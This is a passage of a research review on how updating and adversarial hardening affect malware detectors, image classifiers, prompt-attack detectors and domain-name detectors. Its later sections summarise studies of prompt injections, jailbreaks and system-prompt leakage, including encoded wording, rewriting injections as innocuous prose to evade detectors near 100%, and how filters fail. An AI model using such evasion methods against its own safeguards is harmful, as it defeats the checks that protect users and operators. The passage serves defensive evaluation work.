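Security companies periodically retrain their detectors on new samples, some of which analysts have labeled. Hardening a detector might make it slower to learn from these samples, and retraining might undo the hardening. Experiments on Android malware show that ordinary updates do make hardened detectors easier to evade, but there is much less evidence on whether hardening slows learning.

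### Monthly updates with and without hardening

McFadden and colleagues tested both effects with the seven Android detectors and the automated attacker from their hardening tests. Each month, every updated detector received labels for 400 new apps, chosen because the detector was uncertain about them. In a variant called robust active learning, the attacker also made altered copies of that month's malware, and the researchers added them to the update.

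The table shows F1 scores (out of 100), averaged over up to three years, and the success rates of two attackers, one with full access to the detector and one that saw only its verdicts.

| Detectors | F1 | Attack success, full access | Attack success, verdicts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, never updated | 26.7 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Ordinary, updated | 49.8 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardened, never updated | 29.5 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
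| Hardened, updated | 47.9 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Hardened, robust active learning | 49.0 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating raised the F1 score of the ordinary detectors by 23.1 points and that of the hardened ones by 18.4. The hardened detectors started 2.8 points higher and ended only 1.9 points lower, so the 4.7-point gap in gains may overstate any difference in how quickly they learn.

An average over several years can't show how that gap arose. Over 36 months, each of these patterns would produce a difference of about 1.9 points:

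- The hardened detectors score 1.9 points lower every month, because hardening makes them slightly less accurate.
- They score 5.6 points lower for the first year and the same afterwards. They were 5.6 points behind in the first month of the study, so an initial loss that lasted a year would account for the whole gap.
- They score 5.7 points lower in one month out of three, whenever new families arrive, and then catch up.

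Only the last pattern would mean that hardened detectors recover more slowly from new attacks. Each detector also selected its own samples for labelling, so the hardened and ordinary versions were trained on different sets of apps.

Robust active learning gives some evidence that hardening does not greatly slow learning. It adds new altered samples each month, so it involves more hardening than the ordinary updates, yet it produced a higher F1 score. That score, 49.0, did not differ significantly from the 49.8 of ordinary detectors that were updated. The altered copies may have helped simply by adding more malicious examples to each update, so this doesn't prove that hardening leaves learning speed unchanged.

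### Hardening a detector that has just learned

Li and colleagues studied AdvDA, a Windows malware detector that learns each month from a fixed collection of older samples and 500 labelled files drawn at random from the latest month. The random draw avoids the problem of a detector influencing which files get labelled.

AdvDA converts each file into an image and uses three neural networks. The first, $g$, turns the image into a list of features, and the second, $f$, classifies the file from those features. The third, called the discriminator, tries to tell whether the file is from the old collection or the latest month. Training looks for features that classify files well but give the discriminator little to work with:

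$$\min_{g,f}\; L_{\text{old}}+\lambda_1 L_{\text{new}}+\lambda_2\,\Omega$$

Here $L_{\text{old}}$ and $L_{\text{new}}$ are the classification losses on old and new files, $\Omega$ is higher when the discriminator separates the two groups more easily, and the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the balance between these terms. If old and new files have similar features, the classifier can apply what it learned from the many old samples to the few new ones. This method is called adversarial domain adaptation, where "adversarial" refers to the contest between the networks, not to attackers.

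The old malware dated from March to May 2024. Li and colleagues adapted the detector to one month's files and tested it on the next month's, repeating this for each test month from August to December. In each test month, 35% to 50% of the malware families had not appeared the month before.

To harden AdvDA, the researchers continued training the adapted model on two kinds of altered input. In the first, every pixel of the image is changed slightly, and the result may not correspond to any working program. The second comes from MalGuise, which changes the program itself by rerouting some function calls through added code that contains instructions with no effect.

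The table shows averages over the five test months and false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. In both rows for pixel changes, the hardening used altered versions of both old and new files.

| Alterations used in hardening | Unaltered malware detected | Success of large pixel changes | Success of program changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 100% | 12.9% |
| Small pixel changes | 66.6% | 75.9% | 13.8% |
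| Large pixel changes | 57.5% | 12.1% | 10.2% |
| Program changes, new malware only | 70.0% | 100% | 5.1% |
| Program changes, old and new malware | 31.3% | 100% | 3.2% |

Hardening did not always reduce detection of the next month's malware. Training on program changes to new malware lowered detection by almost nothing. Training on small pixel changes lowered it by about four points, no more than the usual variation between months, while training on large pixel changes lowered it by about 13 points.

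Extending the program changes to old malware lowered detection by 39 points. In that version, altered files that had evaded the detector replaced the unaltered old malware in the training data. The remaining examples were typical of neither ordinary old malware nor new malware, and Li and colleagues suggest this is why detection fell so far. The loss may therefore come from removing useful examples rather than from robustness itself.

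AdvDA learned from the new month before the researchers hardened it, so these results show how much of that learning remained after hardening, not whether hardening slows learning. The number of labels was always 500, and the study does not report detection separately for families that were new that month.

Retraining time also affects how soon a detector recovers. A monthly update took about 15 minutes without hardening and about 45 minutes when the detector was hardened with program changes to new malware. Changing old malware as well raised the time to more than 18 hours, nearly all of it spent generating the altered files. That would still fit a monthly schedule, but it would delay an emergency update.

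### Protection against one alteration but not another

The table shows that protection against one kind of alteration did not carry over to the other. Li and colleagues attribute this to the different patterns the two attacks leave in the image. One makes small changes to every pixel, while the other changes a few areas.

Protection was also limited to the size of change used in training. The version hardened on small pixel changes let through 3.2% of attacks of that size but 75.9% of larger ones.

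When Li and colleagues used MalGuise against MalConv, the network that takes raw bytes as input, more than 90% of attacks succeeded, so a weak attack does not explain the original detector's resistance to program changes. They suggest that AdvDA's image network is not very sensitive to small local changes.

However, the reported attack success rates may be too low for malware in general. To compare all versions on the same files, the researchers attacked only malware that every version had detected before alteration. This left 54 to 541 files for each combination of month and false-positive rate, and these were the easiest to detect. Files that scored just above the threshold would probably have been easier to disguise.

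### No direct measurement of recovery time

No published study appears to have given a hardened detector and a matching ordinary one the same labelled samples of a new attack and measured how long each took to recover. The evidence is indirect and mixed.

In the MalSets study, Herzog and colleagues updated more than a dozen kinds of Android detector with 400 labels a month. Among the linear models, the robust SecSVM had an average F1 score of 26.9, compared with 30.5 for Drebin. Among the neural networks, the robust RAMDA scored 36.3 and the plain DeepDrebin 37.5. The robust designs did slightly worse in both pairs. But these scores are averages over 30 months, and there are none for the same detectors without updates, so we can't tell whether the robust designs learned more slowly or were less accurate throughout.

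While tuning their own models, Herzog and colleagues found that updating on only the latest 400 labels raised F1 by 3.9 points compared with updating on all the labels. Giving less weight to old data can help a detector adapt, but it may also make a hardened detector less robust, because that robustness comes from training on altered copies of old malware.

*Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* compares regular retraining with and without adversarial training, using a public collection of Windows files and another from the antivirus company Avast. Adversarial training made the classifiers more robust, but the altered samples were generally poor predictors of future malware. Artificial samples that imitated past changes in malware families worked better, raising the detection rate by up to 10% in some tests on Avast's data. These results suggest that training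 on slightly altered old malware is a poor substitute for training on new samples, but they don't show that it makes learning from new samples harder.

Training on altered copies can help when the copies are made from samples of the new attack itself. In *Phantomware*, the detector caught nine of ten test samples from the Mira family. After training on two altered copies of the known Mira samples, it also caught the tenth. But such training also increased false alarms.

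The best evidence that hardening can help later learning still comes from tests on photographs by Salman and colleagues, and those results may not apply to malware.

### Why updated detectors became easier to evade

There is more direct evidence that learning weakens hardening. In the experiment by McFadden and colleagues, ordinary updates to hardened detectors raised the success rate of the attacker with full access from 0.1% to 19.4%. The same attacker almost never succeeded against hardened detectors without updates, so the updates must have caused the rise. The updated detectors were still far harder to evade than ordinary ones, against which the attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time.

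The updates could have had this effect in two ways. The detectors may have lost some of their resistance to altered versions of old malware, or they may have kept it but learned to detect new malware without learning to resist altered versions of it. When a detector starts to catch new families, more files also count towards the attack success rate.

Suppose an updated detector catches 600 files from the old family Tallow and 400 from the new family Quern. It still catches every altered Tallow file, but 194 altered Quern files get past it. The attack success rate against it is 19.4%, even though it has lost none of its original protection. A detector that had not been updated and caught only the Tallow files would have a rate of 0%.

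The study doesn't report attack success separately for old and new malware, so we can't tell how much each explanation contributed. This matters because developers need to keep altered Tallow files in the training data if the detector is losing old protection, but need to create altered Quern files if it never had protection for Quern.

Robust active learning adds altered copies of the latest malware to its updates, which addresses the lack of protection for new malware. The updates also keep training the detector to ignore the same kinds of modification, so they may help preserve older protection. With this method, the full-access attacker succeeded only 0.6% of the time, and the detectors kept almost all the accuracy they gained from updating.

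This result probably overstates how well the updated detectors would resist an attacker who adapts. The attackers used strategies learned during the original training period, and the researchers did not retrain them against the updated detectors. In the main hardening test, by contrast, an attacker trained against the hardened detectors succeeded 9.9% of the time. The two tests used different malware samples, but the difference suggests that testing with a fixed attacker underestimates how often attacks would succeed. Robust active learning also used the same set of program modifications throughout, so the test doesn't show how well the updated detectors would resist other modifications.

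### Forgetting old attacks on images

Image experiments can isolate forgetting because the images and their classes stay the same and only the attack changes. Dai and colleagues trained a classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, to resist changes of limited total size (an $\ell_2$ limit). They then continued training it (fine-tuning) for ten passes through the training images, using a different attack, StAdv, which slightly distorts an image by shifting its pixels.

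Accuracy on StAdv images rose from 2.1% to 54.5%, but accuracy under the original $\ell_2$ attack fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on $\ell_\infty$ changes, in which no pixel can change by more than a set amount. Accuracy under the $\ell_2$ attack recovered to 70.5%, while accuracy on StAdv images fell to 11.2%. The $\ell_\infty$ training evidently also taught the model to resist $\ell_2$ changes but undid most of what it had learned about StAdv distortions, so how much a model forgets depends on which attack it learns next.

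To reduce forgetting, Dai and colleagues added a penalty to the training objective, a technique called regularisation. Let $h(x)$ be the list of scores that the classifier gives to the possible classes of image $x$, and let $C(x)$ be the set of altered versions an attacker may create. The attacker can move the scores for image $x$ by at most a distance $r(x)$, and the penalty $R$ is the average of this distance over the $m$ training images:

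$$r(x)=\max_{a\in C(x)}\lVert h(a)-h(x)\rVert_2,\qquad R=\frac{r(x_1)+\cdots+r(x_m)}{m}$$

Ordinary adversarial training only needs the correct class to keep a high score after alteration. The penalty also discourages changes in the other scores.

A mathematical bound explains why this might help. Let $L_1$ and $L_2$ be the model's losses under two attacks, with $L_1$ the larger, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the average distances by which the attacks can move the scores. Then, with high probability,

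$$L_1-L_2\ \le\ M(d_1+d_2)+D$$

The constant $M$ limits how fast the loss can change with the scores, and $D$ accounts for sampling error. If neither attack can move the scores far, a model that does well under one must do almost as well under the other. But the bound does not guarantee that reducing $d_1$ will also reduce $d_2$, so only experiments can show whether the penalty helps against attacks outside the training data.

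In the CIFAR-10 experiment it helped considerably. The table shows accuracy before and after fine-tuning on StAdv.

| Images | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 91.2% → 80.9% | 89.4% → 87.2% |
| $\ell_2$ attack (old) | 69.7% → 45.5% | 69.8% → 62.2% |
| StAdv attack (new) | 2.1% → 54.5% | 48.2% → 61.5% |

With the penalty, accuracy under the old attack fell by about 8 points instead of 24. The model trained with it was also much more resistant to the new attack at the start and ended with higher accuracy on it, but gained only 13 points on StAdv images, compared with 52 for the model trained without it. Judging learning speed by the size of the gain would make the better model look like the slower learner. The comparison of 23.1 and 18.4 points for Android malware has the same problem.

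All the models in this experiment were already hardened when fine-tuning began, so it doesn't test whether an unhardened model would have learned StAdv faster. It also tests new evasion techniques rather than new attack families.

Dai and colleagues then added a fourth attack, which changes an image's colours. They compared fine-tuning on only the latest attack with a replay method that also kept training on the earlier attacks, more often on those the model performed worst against. The next table shows the share of images the final models classified correctly under all four attacks.

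| Fine-tuning method | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Latest attack only | 2.5% | 19.2% |
| Replay of earlier attacks | 29.4% | 34.9% |

Replay made the larger difference, and adding the penalty improved the result further. Retraining from scratch on all four attacks reached 37.4% but took 61 hours, compared with 27 hours for the whole sequence using replay and the penalty. On two other image datasets, Dai and colleagues found that retraining from scratch worked better than fine-tuning.

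The kind of penalty also mattered. Penalising changes in the scores under random noise took less computation and made the initial model more resistant to unforeseen attacks, but it often reduced robustness when used during fine-tuning. A defence that prepares a model for unknown attacks may therefore not be the best way to preserve protection during later updates.

### Protection built into the model

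A detector whose robustness comes from its structure doesn't have to relearn it after each update. MalSets and the other monotone detectors kept their full resistance to added content through every monthly update, even though Herzog and colleagues fine-tuned MalSets on only the latest 400 labels. That practice could easily weaken protection learned from examples.

For this kind of attack, and at a cost in F1, the structure removes the conflict between learning new malware and preserving robustness.

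Detectors without such a guarantee can become more robust through updates if the new training data include altered malware. The MalSets study added such malware to monthly updates and found that the benefit varied widely between detectors. The table compares F1 and attack success with and without the altered malware.

| Detector | F1, ordinary updates | F1, altered malware in updates | Attack success, ordinary updates | Attack success, altered malware in updates |
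|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.6 | 32.3 | 100% | 26.0% |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 17.4 | 100% | 55.4% |
| RAMDA | 36.3 | 25.2 | 64.4% | 36.2% |
| SecSVM | 26.9 | 5.5 | 100% | 85.8% |
| Drebin | 30.5 | 0.0 | 100% | 100% |

The F1 scores for ordinary updates were measured on unaltered malware, and those in the next column on malware altered to evade detection, so the difference can't be attributed to learning alone. The same labelling budget can still have very different effects, since DRMD became much harder to evade while Drebin gained no protection.

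Updates can either weaken or strengthen a detector against evasion, depending on what they contain and how the detector learns from them. A detector designed to resist evasion does not necessarily learn well from evasive malware. SecSVM, which has such a design, had an F1 score of only 5.5 under attack, far below that of several detectors with no special protection.

### Loss of robustness as detectors age

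Leaving a detector unchanged to preserve its robustness also has drawbacks. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) examines them using KronoDroid, a dataset of Android apps from 2008 to 2020. The researchers trained seven kinds of detector, none of them hardened, and tested them on altered apps from the same year as the training data and from later years.

They used two sets of features, collected on both real phones and emulators, which are programs that imitate a phone. One set recorded what an app declares, such as the permissions it requests. The other counted its system calls, the requests it makes to the operating system while running.

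The main measure was the loss of accuracy on altered apps compared with a test on apps from the training year:

$$\text{RobustDrop}=\text{accuracy under attack}_{\text{same year}}-\text{accuracy under attack}_{\text{later year}}$$

This loss tended to be larger when the gap between training and testing was longer. Spearman's rank correlation between the two was 0.76 for declared features on emulators and 0.69 on phones. For system calls, it was 0.68 on emulators and 0.56 on phones.

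These correlations do not by themselves show that old detectors are easier to fool, because accuracy under attack also falls when a detector misclassifies more unaltered apps, as ageing detectors do. For detectors that use system calls, the attack reversed no more than 0.3% of correct verdicts on average, so errors on unaltered apps must explain nearly all of the drop. The evidence that detectors become easier to fool is stronger for those that use declared features, where the attack reversed about a fifth of correct verdicts and accuracy under attack often fell faster than accuracy on unaltered apps.

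The researchers also retrained the detectors on all earlier years combined. In the next table, the first figure in each cell is for detectors trained on a single year and the second is for the retrained detectors.

| Features | Accuracy, unaltered apps | Accuracy under attack | Attack success | RobustDrop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared, emulator | 80.7% → 82.7% | 49.8% → 56.3% | 22.2% → 25.6% | 10.5 → 3.6 |
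| Declared, phone | 86.1% → 87.4% | 59.6% → 61.5% | 18.2% → 23.6% | 9.6 → 1.4 |
| System calls, emulator | 74.3% → 60.5% | 72.8% → 57.2% | 0.3% → 3.1% | 18.0 → 22.7 |
| System calls, phone | 78.2% → 69.3% | 77.3% → 66.6% | 0.2% → 2.6% | 16.9 → 18.7 |

Retraining reduced the loss of robustness (RobustDrop) for declared features but increased it for system calls. Attack success rose in all four cases. For declared features on phones, RobustDrop fell by 8.2 points, but accuracy under attack rose by only 1.9, so the improvement is smaller than RobustDrop suggests. The retrained detectors probably also did worse in the same-year test, which would make their later decline look smaller.

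More training data did not fully explain the improvement. With a much smaller retraining sample from the same years, RobustDrop for declared features was 6.8 points on emulators and 3.6 on phones, still lower than with a single year of data. Using only the three most recent years gave less improvement or none. Older examples seem to have helped detectors that use declared features stay accurate on altered apps, but for system calls they may have preserved patterns that no longer applied.

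The study also shows how an ineffective attack can make detectors look robust. Besides the attack behind these figures, the researchers tried SPSA, which estimates useful changes by testing small random ones. They then rounded the altered features to valid values, a step called projection. An app either requests a permission or doesn't, so projection rounds a change from 0 to 0.3 back to 0, undoing the change.

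With declared features, SPSA initially changed nine features per app, but projection removed every change. The detectors therefore received the original apps, and SPSA's success rate was zero. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* warns against treating that result as evidence of robustness. The other attack still changed between four and five declared features after projection. Neither attack produced actual apps, so some of the altered feature lists may not correspond to any working program.

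## Do detectors of prompt attacks and malicious domains show the same gap?

Detectors of prompt attacks and malicious domain names also miss many attacks unlike those in their training data, but the size of the gap depends heavily on what researchers count as new. Most studies in these fields measure only how well detectors catch new attacks. One study of domain names also compared hardened and unhardened detectors, and its results contradict the claim that hardening lowers detection of new families.

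### Families of prompt attacks

Applications built on large language models combine the developer's instructions with text from users, web pages or emails. A prompt attack is text written to make the model ignore those instructions or its safety training. Prompt injections redirect the model to the attacker's task, jailbreaks make it produce content it would normally refuse, and prompt-leakage attacks get it to reveal the developer's hidden instructions. A prompt-attack detector is a separate classifier that scores incoming text, usually before the model acts on it.

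Prompt attacks have no shared source code to define a family, so researchers group them by goal, writing style or the tool that generated them. Two groups that differ only in style are like disguised versions of one malware family, while a group with a different goal and method is more like a separate family. Withholding a group from training may therefore test whether a detector catches a new evasion technique rather than a new family.

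### Withheld ways of writing an attack

In *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, Akhi (2026) trained a detector on synthetic prompts. Its accuracy was 100% on a random 10% of the training pool, but about 70% of those test prompts began with the same 50 characters as a training prompt. When Akhi withheld three attack types and also used new documents and wording in the test, accuracy fell to 75.5%. Calling every prompt malicious would have scored 66%.

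A repeat of the second test, with an accuracy of 75.3%, shows where the errors were:

| Test prompts | Number | Classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks of types present in training | 323 | 100% |
| Withheld: encoded or scrambled wording | 300 | 18.2% |
| Withheld: instruction divided into parts | 180 | 88.1% |
| Withheld: other languages | 8 | 75.0% |
| Harmless prompts | 418 | 92% |

The detector caught about 45% of attacks from the three withheld types and raised false alarms on about 8% of harmless prompts. It caught every attack of the familiar types, even though their wording was also new, so new wording alone can't explain the misses. The withheld types are new evasion techniques, because they kept the same malicious intent and changed only how the attacker expressed it.

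Whether an attack is new also depends on the detector. ProtectAI v2, a published detector built on the same language model with different training data, caught all 300 attacks with encoded or scrambled wording but only about 80% of the types that Akhi's detector never missed.

After Akhi added just 24 examples of the two larger withheld types to the training data, the detector's accuracy on the remaining attacks and the harmless prompts rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. However, all 24 examples were malicious, and the detector learned to treat the encoding itself as a sign of attack. In a further test with new kinds of encoding, detection of malicious prompts rose from 23.3% to 96.0%, but correct verdicts on harmless encoded prompts fell from 92.0% to 9.3%. A test of recovery time that left out harmless encoded prompts would have shown only the improvement.

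### Near-perfect detection of withheld families

*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports a very different result for a system called AdvGuard. AdvGuard links each query in a session to the most similar earlier query, if the two are similar enough. A classifier then classifies the resulting network by the pattern and strength of its links, without using the text. When the researchers withheld each of four attack tools in turn, it caught an average of 99.98% of the withheld attacks and raised no false alarms.

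The four tools are probably too alike for this to count as detection of new families. All of them try to extract hidden instructions by sending many related queries, and the classifier measures that repetition. A much simpler signal also separated these attacks from ordinary conversations. A detector that read each query on its own caught 69% of the attacks, and adding a statistical test on the total similarity of linked queries raised this to 100% without the network classifier.

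A harder test would withhold an attack that succeeds with a single query, or one whose queries have little in common. Nayan and colleagues acknowledge that very short sessions and queries in widely varied styles may escape detection. The 99.98% figure is also for whole networks of queries. When the full system classified individual queries mixed with ordinary traffic, it caught 91.1% to 100% of the queries from the same four tools, with false-positive rates of up to 3.4%.

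The attack categories in other prompt-attack studies may also differ little from one another. *BASIS* (2026) describes small classifiers that each read a language model's internal signals and were each trained on one of six types of injection. Every classifier ranked attacks of all six types above harmless text without error, which suggests that the six types produce similar signals.

*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) reports testing a detector on prompt injections that wait for a trigger and were built entirely from components absent from its training data. The detector caught 88.0% of them when they were hidden in ordinary documents, with a 4.7% false-positive rate. Without the surrounding text, its AUROC was 0.9999, but the paper warns that a score so close to 1 could come from either generalisation or a shortcut.

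### Confidence in wrong verdicts

An application may treat a detector's low score as evidence that a text is safe. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) examined how reliable those scores are when the kind of attack changes. Biswas set the thresholds of three published detectors so that each gave 1% false alarms on harmless prompts that users might type directly, then tested them at the same thresholds on other inputs, including documents with an injection added at the end.

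| | ProtectAI v2 | Prompt-Guard-2, larger | Prompt-Guard-2, smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injections missed | 54.8% | 53.2% | 83.7% |
| Injections in documents missed, harmful content | 65.0% | 21.7% | 90.0% |
| Injections in documents missed, harmless-sounding | 69.3% | 69.3% | 96.7% |
| Jailbreaks missed | 13.6% | 1.0% | 8.3% |
| False alarms on harmless documents | 39.7% | 14.5% | 2.7% |

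The detectors' confidence in their misses was consistently high, even though their miss rates varied greatly. Biswas measures this confidence as the average of $1-p$ over the missed attacks, where $p$ is the detector's score for the probability of an attack. The average was between 0.99 and 1.00 wherever there were enough misses to calculate it.

That figure had to be high because the thresholds were 0.028, 0.004 and 0.021. A missed attack must score below the threshold, so the average could not have been lower than 0.972, 0.996 and 0.979. The scores of all attacks, caught or missed, are better evidence. The larger Prompt-Guard-2 gave injections with harmful content an average score of about 0.09. It caught most of them because its threshold was even lower, but an application that read the scores as probabilities would have treated these documents as fairly safe.

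Calibration error, a standard check of a detector's scores, can be low despite this problem. It measures how far the scores differ from the actual frequency of attacks. For the same detector and documents, it was 0.06 overall but 0.91 for attacks alone. Only 60 of the 838 documents contained an attack, so an error of 0.91 on those could add no more than about 0.065 to the overall figure.

A detector's false-positive rate can also change when its threshold stays fixed. ProtectAI v2 flagged 1% of harmless direct prompts but almost 40% of harmless documents. Its AUROC on the harmless-sounding injections was 0.42, worse than chance, so moving the threshold would not have made it useful. A general-purpose language model that Biswas used as a detector missed 80.5% of these injections, but it had an AUROC of 0.91 and almost no false alarms. A lower threshold would have caught many of the injections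 it missed. A detector can therefore miss many new attacks because its threshold is badly placed, not only because it can't recognise them.

The choice of test can also change which detector looks best. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) compared several kinds of detector on several collections of unfamiliar prompts, and none was best on all of them. Good ranking scores also did not guarantee good detection at a low false-positive rate.

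### Ten months of jailbreaks

*JAILBREAKSOVERTIME* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) measures how detection declines over time, using about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts from February to December 2023. A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later.

The researchers then retrained the detector every week using its own verdicts as labels, so nobody had to label new prompts. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole test, and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining with correct human labels for every prompt also gave 99.7%.

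Self-labelling works only if most of the labels are right. If the detector mistakes a new kind of jailbreak for a harmless prompt, the next round of training reinforces the mistake. When Piet and colleagues started with one week of human labels instead of a month, the self-trained detector caught 97.3% of jailbreaks at a 0.3% false-positive rate, while one retrained on human labels caught 99.8%. When they also retrained monthly instead of weekly, the self-trained detector caught 95.6%, about the same as a detector that was never updated.

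Choosing only uncertain samples, a common rule in active learning, did not work well either. Retraining on the half of the data with the least certain verdicts reduced detection from 99.8% to 97.8% at a 1% false-positive rate, slightly below the fixed detector's 98.0%. Self-labelling keeps the detector's guesses on uncertain samples, which human analysts could correct.

The dataset may also make gradual learning look easier than it is. The researchers made about 3,000 of the jailbreaks by combining only 76 templates with different harmful requests. They sampled the templates repeatedly, according to their popularity on a public website, so many later jailbreaks shared most of their text with earlier ones. The data also end in 2023, so they don't measure how quickly jailbreaks change today.

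Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor for jailbreaks unlike any in the training data. It checks a prompt's effects instead of its wording. When a language model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the request from the rest of the prompt and replaces it with ten requests for other kinds of harm. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it reports a jailbreak. The monitor needs no labelled attacks, but it works only after the model has answered.

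On the main dataset the monitor caught 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts and 95.9% of those that had produced a harmful answer, at a 1% false-positive rate. It was therefore worse than the retrained detector on familiar attacks. The order reversed on jailbreaks from two automated tools, neither of which had contributed to the dataset:

| Tool | Caught by retrained detector | Caught by monitor |
|---|---|---|
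| AutoDAN | 9% | 40% |
| GCG | 12% | 59% |

Detecting attacks by their effects can find ones that look nothing like known attacks, though the monitor still missed about half of these. Analysts could label what the monitor finds and add it to the detector's training data, which would address the main weakness of self-labelling.

### Nine years of generated domain names

Malicious domain names provide a longer record. Malware on an infected computer often needs to contact its operator. To make this contact hard to block, some malware uses a domain generation algorithm, which computes many web addresses. The malware tries them in turn, and the operator has to register only a few. A detector is meant to recognise such addresses from their characters alone. Each malware family has its own algorithm, so a new family is closer to Quern than most new types of prompt attack are.

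Lee, Jung and Jeong (2026), in *DRIFT*, trained a detector on domain names from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on each of the next six years without updating it:

| Test year | Malicious names missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2021 | 4.5% | 3.1% |
| 2022 | 4.5% | 3.4% |
| 2023 | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| 2024 | 6.6% | 8.8% |
| 2025 | 6.7% | 9.7% |

The detector missed a growing share of malicious domain names even though it was also flagging more of the harmless ones. If its false-positive rate had stayed fixed, detection would have fallen more steeply. Both error rates jumped in 2024, when the number of malware families in the collection grew from 81 to 148. New families can't explain the additional false alarms, which Lee and colleagues attribute to changes in how legitimate websites choose their names.

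The training data contained 65 families, and another 83 appeared only in the test. The detector missed 14.4% of names from these new families, compared with 5.2% of all malicious names. It caught about 86% of names from new families, which is higher than the average detection rate of any of Zaro's intrusion detectors on withheld attacks. But its false-positive rate was between 3% and 10%, compared with 1% for Zaro's detectors, and the 86% was calculated over all names from new families together instead of averaged across families.

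To counter this decline, Lee and colleagues teach the detector how domain names are built before teaching it which are malicious. This first stage, called pre-training, needs no labels. The model fills in missing pieces of names, puts scrambled names back in order and learns to tell scrambled names from intact ones. Pre-training reduced the miss rate over the six years from 6.8% to 5.2%, with almost the same precision. The advantage over the best competing detector, which missed 5.4%, was smaller.

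Pre-training also made updates simpler. Each year the researchers adjusted only the detector's final layers, using one pass through that year's labelled names. In every test year, this version had a higher F1 score than three other detectors that they retrained in full.

### Evasion tests and the effect of hardening

The studies by Akhi, by Piet and colleagues, and by Lee and colleagues don't measure how well their detectors resist deliberate evasion. Piet and colleagues explicitly assume that attackers don't adapt to the detector. The three studies therefore show only how badly detectors can fail on new attacks.

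Some prompt-attack studies test both failures. *AlignSentinel* (2026) describes an injection detector that transferred well to another benchmark and missed only slightly more attacks when they were adapted to it. Nayan and colleagues placed AdvGuard between a language model and two attack tools that revise their queries in response to the model's answers. The tools recovered the hidden instructions exactly in 73% to 95% of cases without a defence, and in at most 1% with AdvGuard. However, the tools were not designed to hide the similarity between their queries, so an attacker who tried to hide it might do better.

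The detectors in Biswas's study failed both tests. A program without access to the detectors' internals raised their miss rates to nearly 100% by rewriting injections as innocuous prose. Biswas attributes both failures to the detectors responding more to harmful-sounding content than to attempts to redirect the model. For example, ProtectAI v2 gave harmless-sounding instructions an average score of 0.52 on their own but only 0.07 inside an ordinary document. If Biswas is right, training that removed this weakness could reduce both failures.

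Drichel, Meyer and Meyer (2024) tested the trade-off directly in *Towards Robust Domain Generation Algorithm Classification* by comparing hardened and unhardened detectors of generated domain names. They built 32 attacks that alter generated names to make them look harmless, and 19 of these got nearly every name past the unhardened detectors. The attacks could change a name without limit, because almost any unregistered name would work for the malware's operator and users never see the names.

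The researchers hardened the detectors by alternating between two kinds of altered example, real domain names and points in the network's internal representation that might not correspond to any name. To test resistance to new evasion techniques, they left one attack at a time out of training. To test detection of new families, they trained on names from 84 algorithms and kept names from 27 algorithms that appeared later for a final test.

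Drichel and colleagues found that hardening greatly improved resistance to evasion and also improved detection of both known and unknown algorithms. This is the most direct evidence in this report against the claim that hardening lowers detection of new families.

One reason may be that hardening reduced the detectors' reliance on incidental patterns in the training data. The attacks revealed two such patterns that an attacker could easily exploit, and adversarial training weakened their influence. In the linear model of Moayeri and colleagues, hardening could instead increase reliance on incidental patterns. The results may differ because an attacker can rewrite every character of a domain name, so the detector can't safely depend on any incidental pattern.

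Domain names may also be an unusually favourable case. They are short strings from a small set of characters, so altered names from old algorithms may well resemble names from a new one. This is less likely for programs, which can differ in many more ways.
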